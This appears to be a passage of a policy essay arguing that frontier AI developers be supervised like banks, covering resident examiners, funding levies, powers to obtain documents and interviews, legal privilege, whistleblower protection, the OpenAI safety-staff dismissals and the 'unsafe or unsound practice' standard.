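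The office, known as DIGIT, opened its registration portal on 10 November. Hochul had announced its first full-time employee, a deputy director, only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). A research centre at the state university in Binghamton, with $55 million in donations and capital funding, will evaluate AI systems and work with the office to review safety frameworks, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

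This gives New York a list of developers, a contact at each, and a source of money, all of which a supervisor would need. Turning the office into a supervisor would almost certainly take another statute, and the White House already objects to state rules as a patchwork that hinders American companies. One advantage of using a financial regulator is its existing connections. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential AI safety reports through a platform already used in financial regulation.

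### What a developer could get in return

The August blueprint offers developers predictability. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) alleges that the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. *The Frontier Scenario*, ARI's fictional account of the plan in operation, describes the alternative. In it, a company called Unicorn AI gives the government 45 days' notice before using a new model internally. Government testers have 30 days to examine the model, and the company can go ahead if they find nothing wrong. Complying with federal rules would also satisfy any state rule that covers the same conduct and is no stricter.

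These benefits are real, but they don't work as deposit insurance does. The state can take insurance away from one badly run bank, but even a developer that stonewalls its examiners benefits from clear rules. Wills suggests lighter oversight for companies that are forthcoming, which does depend on behaviour. Protection from lawsuits would be a stronger inducement, because developers would value it highly and a regulator could withdraw it. The blueprint sensibly rules this out. Developers that could earn the protection by passing examinations would have less reason to be careful, and examiners would come under heavy pressure to pass them.

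So the regulator has to rely mostly on compulsion. The benefits mainly affect how willingly people inside the company cooperate. Willing cooperation matters more in supervising culture than in examining accounts, since a hostile company can hand over every document and still coach its staff to say nothing.

### Why the examiners should stay

A regulator with a legal hook would probably supervise a developer better through a team assigned to it all year than through annual inspections. Each developer has its own tools, jargon and personalities, and a newcomer would spend most of an annual visit learning them. Safety can also deteriorate quickly between visits, particularly during internal deployment, which has no public release date, and a year-round team has a better chance of noticing. Repeated dealings also encourage good behaviour on both sides, because a company that hides something can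 expect a deeper investigation, and supervisors who make pointless demands can expect less help next time.

Such a team need not sit in the company's offices. Most of the routine work is reading reports, and while the OCC stations staff at large American banks, British regulators mostly do not. For supervising culture, though, an office in the building is probably worth having, because people mention things over lunch that they would not put in a report.

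Dedicated teams are expensive, and among American industries only nuclear power and the largest banks have had them on this scale. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight most important banking groups. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies at the frontier of AI. With so few developers, a regulator would find it hard to compare them but could afford to supervise each one closely. If the number grew to several dozen, the regulator would have to keep full teams for the most important and supervise the rest more lightly.

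In the Unicorn story, 10 to 12 examiners are based permanently at the company. They read internal test results and the records of who escalated what to whom, and why. They don't run the company or approve its research. After two years they know which of its tests are rigorous, and they ask why when a test that used to take six weeks takes two. A separate team from a national laboratory tests the models, so the resident examiners can watch the people.

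Americans for Responsible Innovation expects that the government will eventually have the skill to examine every developer but not enough staff. Its plan therefore shifts some of the work to accredited private verifiers in three phases. In the first, the government does all the examinations. In the second, the developer chooses one verifier for each field of risk, such as cyberattacks, to work alongside the government's examiners. In the third, two verifiers examine each field, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. Developers pay the verifiers through a fund that the regulator runs, similar to the pooled fund Anthropic says it would like. The government always keeps a share of the examinations, and it alone judges whether a developer's safety framework is good enough.

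This may suit the testing of models, but culture supervision should stay with the government's team throughout. If each field of risk had a different verifier, nobody would see the whole company, and frightened staff would have good reason to wonder whether they could trust a verifier their employer had picked. The plan also limits how much of a verifier's revenue can come from one developer. With five developers, a verifier that worked equally for all of them and for nobody else would still get a fifth of its revenue from each.

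### Sizing the workforce and the levy

The table shows what this would cost for five developers, roughly today's number of leading American companies, and for the twelve in the Unicorn story, if developers share the bill equally. The estimates use two invented assumptions, which a real budget would have to replace. The first is that each examiner costs $400,000 a year, including pay, overheads and secure equipment. The second is that a central staff of 60 lawyers, culture specialists and managers costs the same per head, or $24 million a year in total.

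| Examiners per developer | Examiners for 5 developers | Levy on each of 5 | Examiners for 12 developers | Levy on each of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (blueprint, low) | 50 | $8.8 million | 120 | $6.0 million |
| 12 (blueprint, high) | 60 | $9.6 million | 144 | $6.8 million |
| 15 (Federal Reserve, low) | 75 | $10.8 million | 180 | $8.0 million |
| 20 (Federal Reserve, high) | 100 | $12.8 million | 240 | $10.0 million |

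The Federal Reserve's eight teams had 120 to 160 people in total, so supervising twelve developers on the blueprint's scale would take about as many examiners as the Fed used for the largest banks. Each company's levy falls as more companies share the central staff. These figures exclude the people who test models.

If five developers split a $48 million bill equally, each pays $9.6 million. That is about 1 per cent of spending for a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research, but nearly 10 per cent for one that only just meets the blueprint's test of $100 million in training costs, which is a heavy charge on a newcomer. The legislature could instead divide the bill in proportion to spending. If four of the developers spend $5 billion each and the fifth spends $100 million, the fifth pays about $240,000 and the others pay nearly $12 million each. New York's Act calls for "pro rata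 shares" without defining the basis for them, so the office will have to decide.

The law should set who pays and how much, and prevent companies from taking their fees to another regulator. American banks have been able to do this. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide left the OCC for another federal regulator, which had a gentler reputation and gained Countrywide's fees. Congress later abolished that regulator. If several states set up AI supervisors funded by levies, developers might well choose among them in the same way.

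### Companies that arrive late, and companies abroad

Unicorn AI is the twelfth company to come under the imagined law. It plans a training run about four times the threshold and has 60 days to file a safety framework. Examiners arrive a few weeks after that. Since the plan does not require a licence for training, the run could be well under way before the examiners know the company. Under Wills's ban, the company could not start until it had accepted supervision. New York's main duties might not apply until much later, because they depend on the previous year's revenue. A developer funded by investors could train frontier models for years with little revenue and owe the state only a few basic duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

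Adopting Ball and Ramakrishnan's phrase about planned spending would be an easy fix. A company that expected to cross the threshold would have to notify the regulator, which could then interview staff and run a short survey before the large training run began. Examiners could use the results as a baseline for judging whether the pressure of the run had changed how people behaved.

Under the blueprint, a company could also drop out of supervision. If it stopped training but kept selling a powerful model, it would fall below the spending test within a year or so, and its examiners would presumably leave. The law should continue supervision for as long as the company operates a model that once brought it under the rule. The regime would also expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, so a company that disliked its examiners in the eighth year might wait for it to lapse.

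Developers abroad are harder to supervise. New York's Act applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, so a large company in Paris or Hangzhou with customers in New York would have to register. It could file the form and pay the levy from abroad, but New York could not interview its researchers unless the company agreed and its home government did not object.

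Bank supervisors divide the work of overseeing international banks. The home country's supervisor oversees the whole group, the host country's supervisor oversees the local branch, and the two exchange information. Most leading AI developers are American, but the United States has no federal AI supervisor with whom a foreign regulator could do the same. Chip Dispatch reports that Australia is planning a regulator with binding rules for frontier developers. It will face this problem from the start, because the leading developers are based elsewhere.

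A host country can require a company to give supervisors access to its staff as a condition of entering its market. The European Union is probably a large enough market to insist on this, but a developer might decide to do without a smaller one. The condition has even less force against a company that publishes its model for anyone to download, since people in the country can use the model whether or not the company does business there. A supervisor without access to staff can still test the foreign model, but should not claim to know how the people who built it respond to bad news.

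## Powers to obtain documents, interviews and internal access

An evaluator testing a model needs the model, some computing power and somebody to answer technical questions. An examiner who wants to know how the company decided to release that model needs much more, mostly material that companies don't willingly show outsiders.

### What a culture examination has to see

Drafts are often more useful to examiners than minutes. If a model's hacking ability was rated "high" in the fourth draft of a risk assessment and "moderate" in the sixth, an examiner can ask who changed the rating and what evidence arrived in between. Internal messages show who knew about a problem, when they knew, and whether anyone replied. Examiners also need to find out what happened after people gave warnings, including where those people work now.

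Documents leave out what people decided not to write down, so examiners need private interviews with current staff at every level and with former staff, without managers or company lawyers in the room. Examiners have to choose the interviewees, since a company would naturally suggest people who are content. They also need to sit in on meetings and run their own staff survey, as the Dutch supervisors do. These methods work only if staff can be candid without suffering for it.

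The private agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI provide parts of this list, but with conditions. For example, OpenAI has a say over what Apollo may publish from conversations with employees. A legislature that wanted everything on the list could borrow from banking law, where small differences in wording have large effects.

### What bank examiners can demand

The main U.S. power is in section 481 of title 12 of the U.S. Code, which lets an examiner of national banks make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers and agents under oath. The phrase "all the affairs" is useful for supervising culture because it entitles an examiner to ask why the auditors postponed a review as well as to request a loan file.

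Section 1820 of Title 12 of the U.S. Code covers all federally insured banks. Federal banking agencies must fully examine each bank on site at least every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks in good condition. They can take testimony under oath about any matter concerning the bank's affairs or ownership. Examiners can also look into a bank's affiliates as far as necessary to understand how they affect the bank. An AI statute would need a similar clause on affiliates, because a developer may have a corporate or nonprofit parent that makes the important decisions.

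Section 1820 also gives the agencies the powers in section 1818(n), which include issuing subpoenas (legal orders to produce documents or appear for questioning). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Powers of person conducting investigation*, an FDIC investigator can ask a federal district court to enforce a subpoena. In practice, examiners can usually get what they need by asking, because a bank that forced them to go to court would damage its relationship with them for years.

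Congress has given similar powers to the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees only a few firms, namely the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and a group of regional home loan banks. Under section 4641 of the same title of the U.S. Code, its staff can take testimony under oath during any examination.

Section 165 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets British regulators require a firm to hand over information and documents that they reasonably need for their work. Under section 166 they can commission a report on the firm from a "skilled person", typically an accountancy or law firm, and make the firm pay. Either the firm appoints an expert whom the regulator has approved, or the regulator appoints one itself. This could suit AI supervision well, because a regulator short of specialists could appoint METR or Apollo to do much the same work as now, but under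 statutory powers and with the regulator as client. It would not increase the number of experts, though, and their ties to the companies would matter more once their reports had legal consequences.

In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) can require documents from the large banks it supervises, examine their books and obtain oral explanations from their staff. It can interview others, probably including most former employees, only with their consent. It can also inspect premises, without warning if necessary. Where national law requires a court's permission, the judge checks that the ECB's decision is authentic and that any coercion is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot reconsider whether the inspection is needed. In Germany, the financial regulator, BaFin, can also send representatives to meetings of a bank's supervisory board and have them speak there. A culture examiner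 would usually learn more from the weekly meetings of the people who report to that board.

### Legal advice and the risk of handing it over

A developer's lawyers will probably take part in any important release decision, and much of what they write will be privileged. Attorney-client privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice. In the United States, a client who shows a privileged document to an outsider normally loses the privilege, and anyone who later sues can demand the document. Most courts apply this rule even when the outsider is the government. As an example, K&L Gates, a law firm, cites a 2012 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California.

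Banks have an exception under section 1828(x) of title 12, which lets them give privileged information to their supervisors in the course of supervision without losing the privilege against anyone else. Lathrop GPM's *Protection for Privileged Information Disclosed to CFPB Clarified* explains that without the exception, a bank would have to choose between making disclosures its regulator requires and protecting its legal advice.

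Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) after the financial crisis without adding it to the list of agencies in section 1828(x), a drafting mistake that could easily be repeated with an AI regulator. Mondaq's *Dodd-Frank Update CFPB Treatment of Privileged Information* describes how the Bureau had to argue that Congress had intended it to have the same authority as older supervisors. The section now includes the Bureau. Any new AI office would also need to be on the list or have a rule of its own.

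A developer also could not rely on the argument that it had no choice but to disclose. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) once gave privileged papers to a defence audit agency and argued that the disclosure was involuntary. According to Mondaq's *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators*, the appeals court replied that MIT had chosen to become a defence contractor. A judge might similarly reason that a developer had chosen to train a model large enough to bring the company under supervision.

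The exception settles what happens after a bank shares its legal advice, but lawyers still dispute whether examiners can compel a bank to share it. JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It* tells in-house lawyers that bank regulators can interview them fully and examine their records. *Banking Regulators' Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* argues the opposite. The dispute does not arise in Britain because the 2000 Act forbids regulators to demand privileged communications.

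For AI, the best choice is probably to combine the British limit, under which examiners could not force a developer to reveal its legal advice, with the American exception, under which the developer could share that advice without waiving privilege. Managers might then copy a lawyer into every awkward discussion about safety to keep it from examiners. To help detect this, the statute could require the company to list each document it withholds, with its date, author and recipients. If a third of the messages about one risk assessment appeared on that list, examiners would have reason to suspect misuse even without reading them.

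### What the law already reaches at AI developers

The European Union has the widest powers of any government over developers' information, and they took effect on 2 August. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and information, Article 92 lets it evaluate models, and Article 93 lets it order corrections (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Full enforcement for models on the market before August 2025 will not begin until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

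The European Commission has considerable powers over the model itself. Under *Article 92*, it can appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code. Detailed rules have applied since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the text on EUR-Lex, a decision requesting access must specify the tools, conditions and deadline, and the access must suit the aims of the evaluation. The consultation draft also mentioned model weights and computing infrastructure, according to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*.

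*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) is right that the EU can inspect models, but neither article lets officials question employees or enter offices. Before requesting access to a model, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its tests, safeguards and internal procedures, but the company chooses who represents it. The Act also gives the Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over products, such as chatbots, that a developer builds on its own model. EU product rules allow such authorities to make on-site inspections, so officials might enter a developer's offices that way, but they would be there to check a product.

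Article 91 may give the Commission more access to evidence about culture than it first appears to. The Commission can request whatever it needs to judge whether a developer complies with the Act, and the Code of Practice, which many developers use to show that they comply, includes a commitment to a healthy risk culture. The AI Office could therefore argue that it needs the minutes of a release meeting or the results of a staff survey. A company could object that the request goes beyond compliance, an objection that a bank examiner entitled to look at "all the affairs of the bank" would not face. The Office has not yet tested the point.

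A power to request information also does little for officials who don't know what to request. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company's blog post, 高 reports. A supervisor in regular contact with the developer would have had a better chance of hearing about it before the post appeared.

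Three US states have passed laws on frontier AI: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). California's law, in force since January, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new model when they release it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. They must also send the state periodic summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. New York's law has much the same structure but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

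ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* points out that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. The more immediate weakness for culture supervision is that summaries and published frameworks reach the state only after the company has settled its disagreements and its lawyers have approved the wording. California officials who read that a developer "considered" a risk have no routine way to find out whether anybody argued about it.

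### Why the Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas are different

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can compel much of what state officials cannot. In October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. It requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and confirmed that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

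The FTC uses these demands to investigate unfair or deceptive conduct towards consumers and to gather evidence before possible litigation. It will not return a year later to check on the companies. Their lawyers will treat each answer as something a judge may read, so an executive they have prepared is unlikely to mention that the safety team has stopped raising concerns.

The two kinds of inquiry can also interfere with each other. If a supervisor passes everything it hears to investigators, staff will treat the supervisor as an investigator too. If it passes on nothing, it may shield a company that deceived the public. A reasonable rule would let the supervisor refer evidence of a serious offence but not routinely send interview notes. Examiners should explain the rule at the start of each interview.

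### Searches, opinions and secrets

An American AI regulator could not simply copy bank examiners' freedom to enter a firm's premises. The Fourth Amendment protects businesses from unreasonable searches, and inspectors generally need a warrant unless the owner agrees. The Supreme Court exempts a few "closely regulated" industries. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it listed four (liquor, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards) and refused to add hotels. AI development probably would not qualify, because it has hardly any history of regulation.

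The statute can address this by letting a company that objects to an inspection go before a neutral decision-maker before it has to comply. The conditional ban that Wills proposes might also help, since a developer would accept examination in return for permission to train. However, courts limit how far a government can require people to give up constitutional rights for a permit, so providing for review before compliance is safer. Documents are easier to obtain than entry. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court accepted that an agency with the right statutory power may demand records just "because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law.

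The First Amendment limits what a regulator can make a company write. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess how their services might harm children and give those assessments to the state on request. The judges thought the state was probably forcing businesses to express opinions on a contested subject. An order to "assess the health of your safety culture" could face the same objection. The regulator can avoid the problem by asking for documents the company already has and writing the assessment itself, which is also better practice.

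Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle than developers may suggest, because culture examiners need to know who overruled whom and seldom need to know how the disputed model was designed. They could read sensitive papers on the company's own computers and take away only notes. Criminal law can also deter leaks. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of information from a bank examination report* makes it an offence for an examiner to improperly reveal the names of a bank's borrowers or their collateral. A similar law for AI examiners could cover model designs, training methods and unpublished results.

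Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, need stricter handling because anyone who copies them has the model. Culture examiners don't need the weights, so they should have no access to them. The statute should reserve that access for the separate team that tests models. The regulator's files would still attract spies, since they would bring together the weak points of every leading developer and the names of unhappy staff.

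The hardest problem is that staff may write less once they know an examiner will read their messages. They can phone instead, set messages to disappear, or write "let's discuss" in place of a blunt objection. This also hurts the company, because engineers need to know six months later why their predecessors made a decision. Examiners can reduce the damage by asking for a few weeks of messages about one named decision instead of a whole archive, and by never basing a finding on a single careless remark. The law can require developers to keep the drafts and minutes of release decisions for several years. Some self-censorship will remain, which is a reason to give more weight to interviews.

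### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI this autumn shows why staff need to know what they may tell outsiders. On 1 October the company confirmed that it had parted with three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A spokesperson said the company's investigation had found that they mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

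Korbak had been the technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Both studied whether people can still monitor models by reading their reasoning. Wang managed safety programmes. A week later the three published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. In it they denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and denied leaking a story about a technique that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor.

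The three gave different accounts of why OpenAI dismissed them. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, with nothing in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said she was dismissed for opening an executive's email. By her account, she had access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the mistake to the executive within minutes.

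OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, and it did not publicly connect the dismissals with METR. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was part of the complaint. In an internal memo, a research leader agreed "strongly" with the letter's recommendations and denied that OpenAI dismisses people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

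Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. Companies do have to protect secrets, and the three had access to some of the most sensitive ones. But Korbak and colleagues concede that OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation as it went along, so it matters a great deal which rules applied on the day of each conversation. The letter expressed fears that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR and that former colleagues would now be afraid to speak. OpenAI agreed new assessments with METR in November, but the second fear is harder to check from outside.

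An examiner with a bank supervisor's powers could have checked much of this in two weeks. The examiner would ask for the policy in force in September, Korbak's messages to METR, the IT department's record of Wang's request and the notes of the meetings where managers decided on the dismissals. The examiner would then interview the remaining safety staff to find out whether they had become more cautious, whatever the reasons for the dismissals.

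### Protecting people who talk to examiners

In 2024, thirteen people, including current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed an open letter calling for protection from retaliation. They said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

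SB 53 now protects some of these people in California. A developer may not punish staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a breach of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. If Korbak's account is right, these protections would have helped him little, because they don't cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR.

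Bank employees have somewhat wider protection. Section 1831j of title 12 forbids a bank to dismiss or penalise an employee for telling a federal banking agency about a possible breach of the law, gross mismanagement, an abuse of authority or a substantial danger to the public. This is still too narrow for supervising culture, because it might not protect a researcher who tells an examiner that her team has stopped reporting odd results before launches.

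An AI statute should therefore protect any truthful answer that staff, including contractors and former employees, give an examiner on any subject. It should also cancel any contract term that would prevent the answer. The same protection should apply when they talk to a private evaluator appointed by the regulator, but it need not cover what they say to a journalist or to a friend at a rival company. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for clear rules on working with outside organisations, and a legal channel with known limits would give staff at least one such rule.

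Protecting interviewees from retaliation is awkward, because an examiner who complains about one dismissal may reveal that the person had talked. A better approach is to require the company to report every departure from its safety teams, with written reasons for each dismissal. Examiners can then privately compare these reports with their list of interviewees without revealing who was on it. Interviewing many people, including some with no complaints, makes the sources harder to guess.

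### Requests for one release decision

Suppose a developer released a model in May. It had planned six weeks of tests for misuse in cyberattacks but finished them in two. An early draft of its risk report warned that nobody had tested one of the safeguards, and the published report left the warning out. Supervisors want to know how the company treated the warning. The table lists what they would request, the legal basis a US bank examiner would have for each request, and the legal basis available today at an AI developer.

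| Request | US bank examiner | AI developer today |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and published model report | Sections 481 and 1820 | California and New York require publication; signatories of the EU Code also send reports to the AI Office |
| Full test results and the original schedule | Sections 481 and 1820 | EU Article 91 |
| Every draft of the risk report, with comments | Sections 481 and 1820 | Article 91, if the AI Office can connect the drafts with compliance |
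| Minutes and papers of the release meeting | Sections 481 and 1820 | Article 91, on the same condition |
| Messages about the tests in the eight weeks before release | Sections 481 and 1820 | Article 91, with a weaker case; FTC demand in an investigation |
| Legal advice on the release | Disputed; section 1828(x) preserves privilege if the bank shares it | By agreement; sharing it may waive privilege in the United States |
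| Private interviews with 15 people chosen by the examiners | Testimony under oath, sections 481 and 1820 | By agreement; FTC testimony in an investigation |
| Seats at the next two release meetings | No express right in these sections; by agreement | By agreement |
| A staff survey run by the supervisor | No express right in these sections; by agreement | By agreement; the AI Office could ask for the company's own survey |
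| Concerns raised internally, and what happened to those who raised them | Sections 481 and 1820 | California requires the channel but gives the state no routine access to the reports; Article 91 is arguable |
| Access to the model | Not applicable | Article 92, or a voluntary agreement with a safety institute |

American officials relying only on the state laws would have the published report, which doesn't mention the warning, so they would have no reason to ask about it. The AI Office might obtain the drafts and see that the warning disappeared between the third and fourth. It could then write to the company, which would probably reply that the authors had revised the text after internal review.

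With a bank examiner's powers, the supervisors could ask the person who deleted the sentence why she did it. She might explain that the head of product had written "are we sure we want to say this?" in the margin, and that she took it as an instruction. The head of product, interviewed separately, might say that he meant it as a real question and expected her to defend the sentence. The supervisors would then ask the other authors how they read such comments, and check earlier reports for other sentences deleted after a manager queried them.

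## "Unsafe or unsound practice" as a legal standard for AI developers

An AI developer can meet its legal duty to publish a risk report even if a researcher deleted a warning from it because of a manager's question in the margin. Examiners who learn of the deletion still need a legal ground for asking the company to change. US bank supervisors can order a bank to stop conduct that no specific rule forbids if it is an "unsafe or unsound practice". An AI statute would need an equivalent standard, but a legislature cannot simply copy this one, because Congress adopted it to protect banks and the funds that insure them.

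### Obeying the rules and still taking the risk

Early international capital rules required banks to hold capital only against promises to lend for more than a year. Tarullo recounts that banks responded by writing many of their credit lines for just under a year. Each line complied, but the banks were probably carrying more risk than regulators had allowed for.

Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital ratios were well above the legal minimum before it failed. At the end of 2022 it reported $15 billion of equity, but counting the losses on its bonds at market prices would have reduced that to about minus $3 billion. The rules allowed a bank of its size to leave those losses out. When its models gave bad results for interest-rate and liquidity risk, the bank changed the models' assumptions instead of its practices.

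A legislature writing rules for AI developers would probably leave bigger gaps than banking law does, because it has less experience with the subject. If the law requires tests before public release, a developer can let its whole staff use the model for months before testing it. If the law lists the dangerous abilities to test for, developers don't have to test for any others. A supervisor who could only enforce the rules would have no power to act in either case.

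### The statute and John Horne's memorandum

Under 12 U.S.C. § 1818, a federal banking agency that believes a bank is engaging in an unsafe or unsound practice, or is about to, can serve a notice of charges that sets out the facts. A hearing normally follows 30 to 60 days later. If the agency finds the charge established, it can order the bank to stop and to take "affirmative action" to correct the results. Breaking a law is a separate ground for an order, so a practice can be unsafe or unsound without breaking any other law.

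Congress did not define "unsafe or unsound practice". In 1966 John Horne, chairman of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which then supervised savings and loan associations, gave a definition that many courts have since treated as authoritative. Under it, an act or omission must be "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation", and its possible consequences, if the conduct continued, must be "abnormal risk or loss or damage" to the institution, its shareholders or the agencies that run the insurance funds.

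The standard requires both imprudence and a risk of harm, so it doesn't cover a careful bank that loses money, since lending always involves risk, or a sloppy bank that endangers nothing. The words "if continued" matter most for culture, because they mean a supervisor can act on a habit before it has hurt anyone. Horne's examples included management habits such as paying excessive dividends, ignoring whether borrowers could repay, and controlling expenses carelessly.

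### How the courts divided

The Fifth Circuit made the fullest argument for a narrow reading in *Gulf Federal Savings and Loan Association v. Federal Home Loan Bank Board* (1981). From 1969 to 1973 Gulf Federal, a lender in Louisiana, signed loan contracts that promised to calculate interest on a 365-day year, but it kept calculating interest on a 360-day year. A borrower with an 8 per cent rate therefore paid about 8.11 per cent. Only one of more than 400 borrowers noticed. The Bank Board called this an unsafe or unsound practice and ordered Gulf Federal to repay the difference. It argued that the lender risked having to refund the money anyway and might lose the public's confidence.

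The court reversed the order and limited "unsafe or unsound practice" to practices with a "reasonably direct effect on an association's financial soundness". The possible refund was small and might never have to be paid, whereas the Board's order would make the loss certain and immediate. The judges also feared that relying on public confidence would lead to "open-ended supervision", in which officials could correct anything the public might think unfair.

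Later courts disagreed, and the OCC's *In the Matter of Patrick Adams* (2014) describes their approaches. Adams had run a Dallas bank that processed cheques that merchants created remotely, without the customer's handwritten signature. OCC staff accused him of failing to manage the risks. An administrative judge applied the *Gulf Federal* test and recommended dismissing the case. The Comptroller, who heads the OCC, rejected that test as inconsistent with the statute and with Horne, but ended the case anyway because sending it back would have taken too long.

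By the OCC's count, the Second, Eighth and Eleventh Circuits supported Horne's broader definition of "unsafe or unsound practice", while the Third had joined the Fifth in narrowing it, so the phrase had a broader meaning in New York than in Texas. The Seventh, Ninth and Tenth had discussed a narrower test without deciding a case on it. The D.C. Circuit asked whether a practice posed a "reasonably foreseeable undue risk to the institution", which the OCC considered compatible with Horne.

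Even Horne's wording concerns harm to the lender and its insurer. Gulf Federal overcharged its borrowers for years, but this did not count as an unsafe practice because the lender remained financially sound. This limit is a bigger obstacle for AI than the split between the circuits.

### What the end of deference changes

In 2014 the OCC thought it could keep Horne's definition even in the Fifth Circuit. *Chevron* (1984) required courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. *Brand X* (2005) usually let an agency keep its interpretation after a court had preferred another, unless the court had found the statute unambiguous. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may find an agency's view persuasive. A bank regulator that disagrees with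 *Gulf Federal* has to persuade judges to abandon it or Congress to override it.

The Fifth Circuit had taken much the same position in 1981, when it held that defining the limits of the Board's powers required "judicial, not administrative, expertise". Three years earlier, in *Groos National Bank*, the same court had said that Congress meant to let the agencies define unsafe practices gradually. An AI regulator's authority should not depend on which of these opinions a judge prefers.

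Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion to define a term. Judges then check that Congress granted the discretion and that the agency stayed within it. Section 1818 contains only a weak grant of this kind. Its phrase "in the opinion of" the agency applies to the decision to bring charges, but a final contested order requires a finding based on the hearing record. A new AI statute could expressly authorize the regulator to define unsafe practices by rule and name the harms the rule should prevent. However, later officials could use the same power to narrow the definition, as two bank regulators have just done.

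### The 2026 rule for banks

In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed the first binding definition of "unsafe or unsound practice". They received 36 comments and published the final rule in the Federal Register on 1 September 2026, and it took effect on 2 November. The Federal Reserve did not join them but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

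The agencies kept Horne's element of imprudence but narrowed the harm element. Horne referred to possible consequences, while the rule requires that the conduct be "likely" to cause material harm to the bank's financial condition or a material risk of loss to the insurance fund, unless it has already harmed the bank. Financial condition means capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. This definition omits management, the only other component that examiners score under CAMELS.

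The rule also restricts the supervisory findings that bankers call matters requiring attention. An examiner can issue one for a breach of banking law, or for imprudent conduct if material financial harm "could reasonably be expected" in foreseeable conditions. That is a lower standard than "likely". Anything less is a "supervisory observation", which the bank may ignore. Examiners may not demand a plan in response, track whether the bank acts on it, or turn it into a finding merely because the bank has ignored it for several years. The OCC (2026) says the aim is to put material financial risks ahead of "policies, process, documentation, and other nonfinancial risks".

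American examiners could now probably offer only an observation to the hypothetical bank whose directors mistook one another's silence for agreement, unless they could connect the silence to a foreseeable loss. They could still consider the silence when rating the bank. But the Dutch supervisors' most useful step, returning later to check whether the chief executive still speaks last, comes close to the tracking that the agencies have prohibited.

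There is a reasonable case for the rule. One commenter complained that a high share of findings concerned non-financial matters and that bank staff spent more and more time answering examiners. Tarullo found that Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors focused almost entirely on its process for managing liquidity while its actual liquidity got worse. The agencies believe their new standard for findings would have allowed examiners to challenge the bank's exposure to rising interest rates in 2022.

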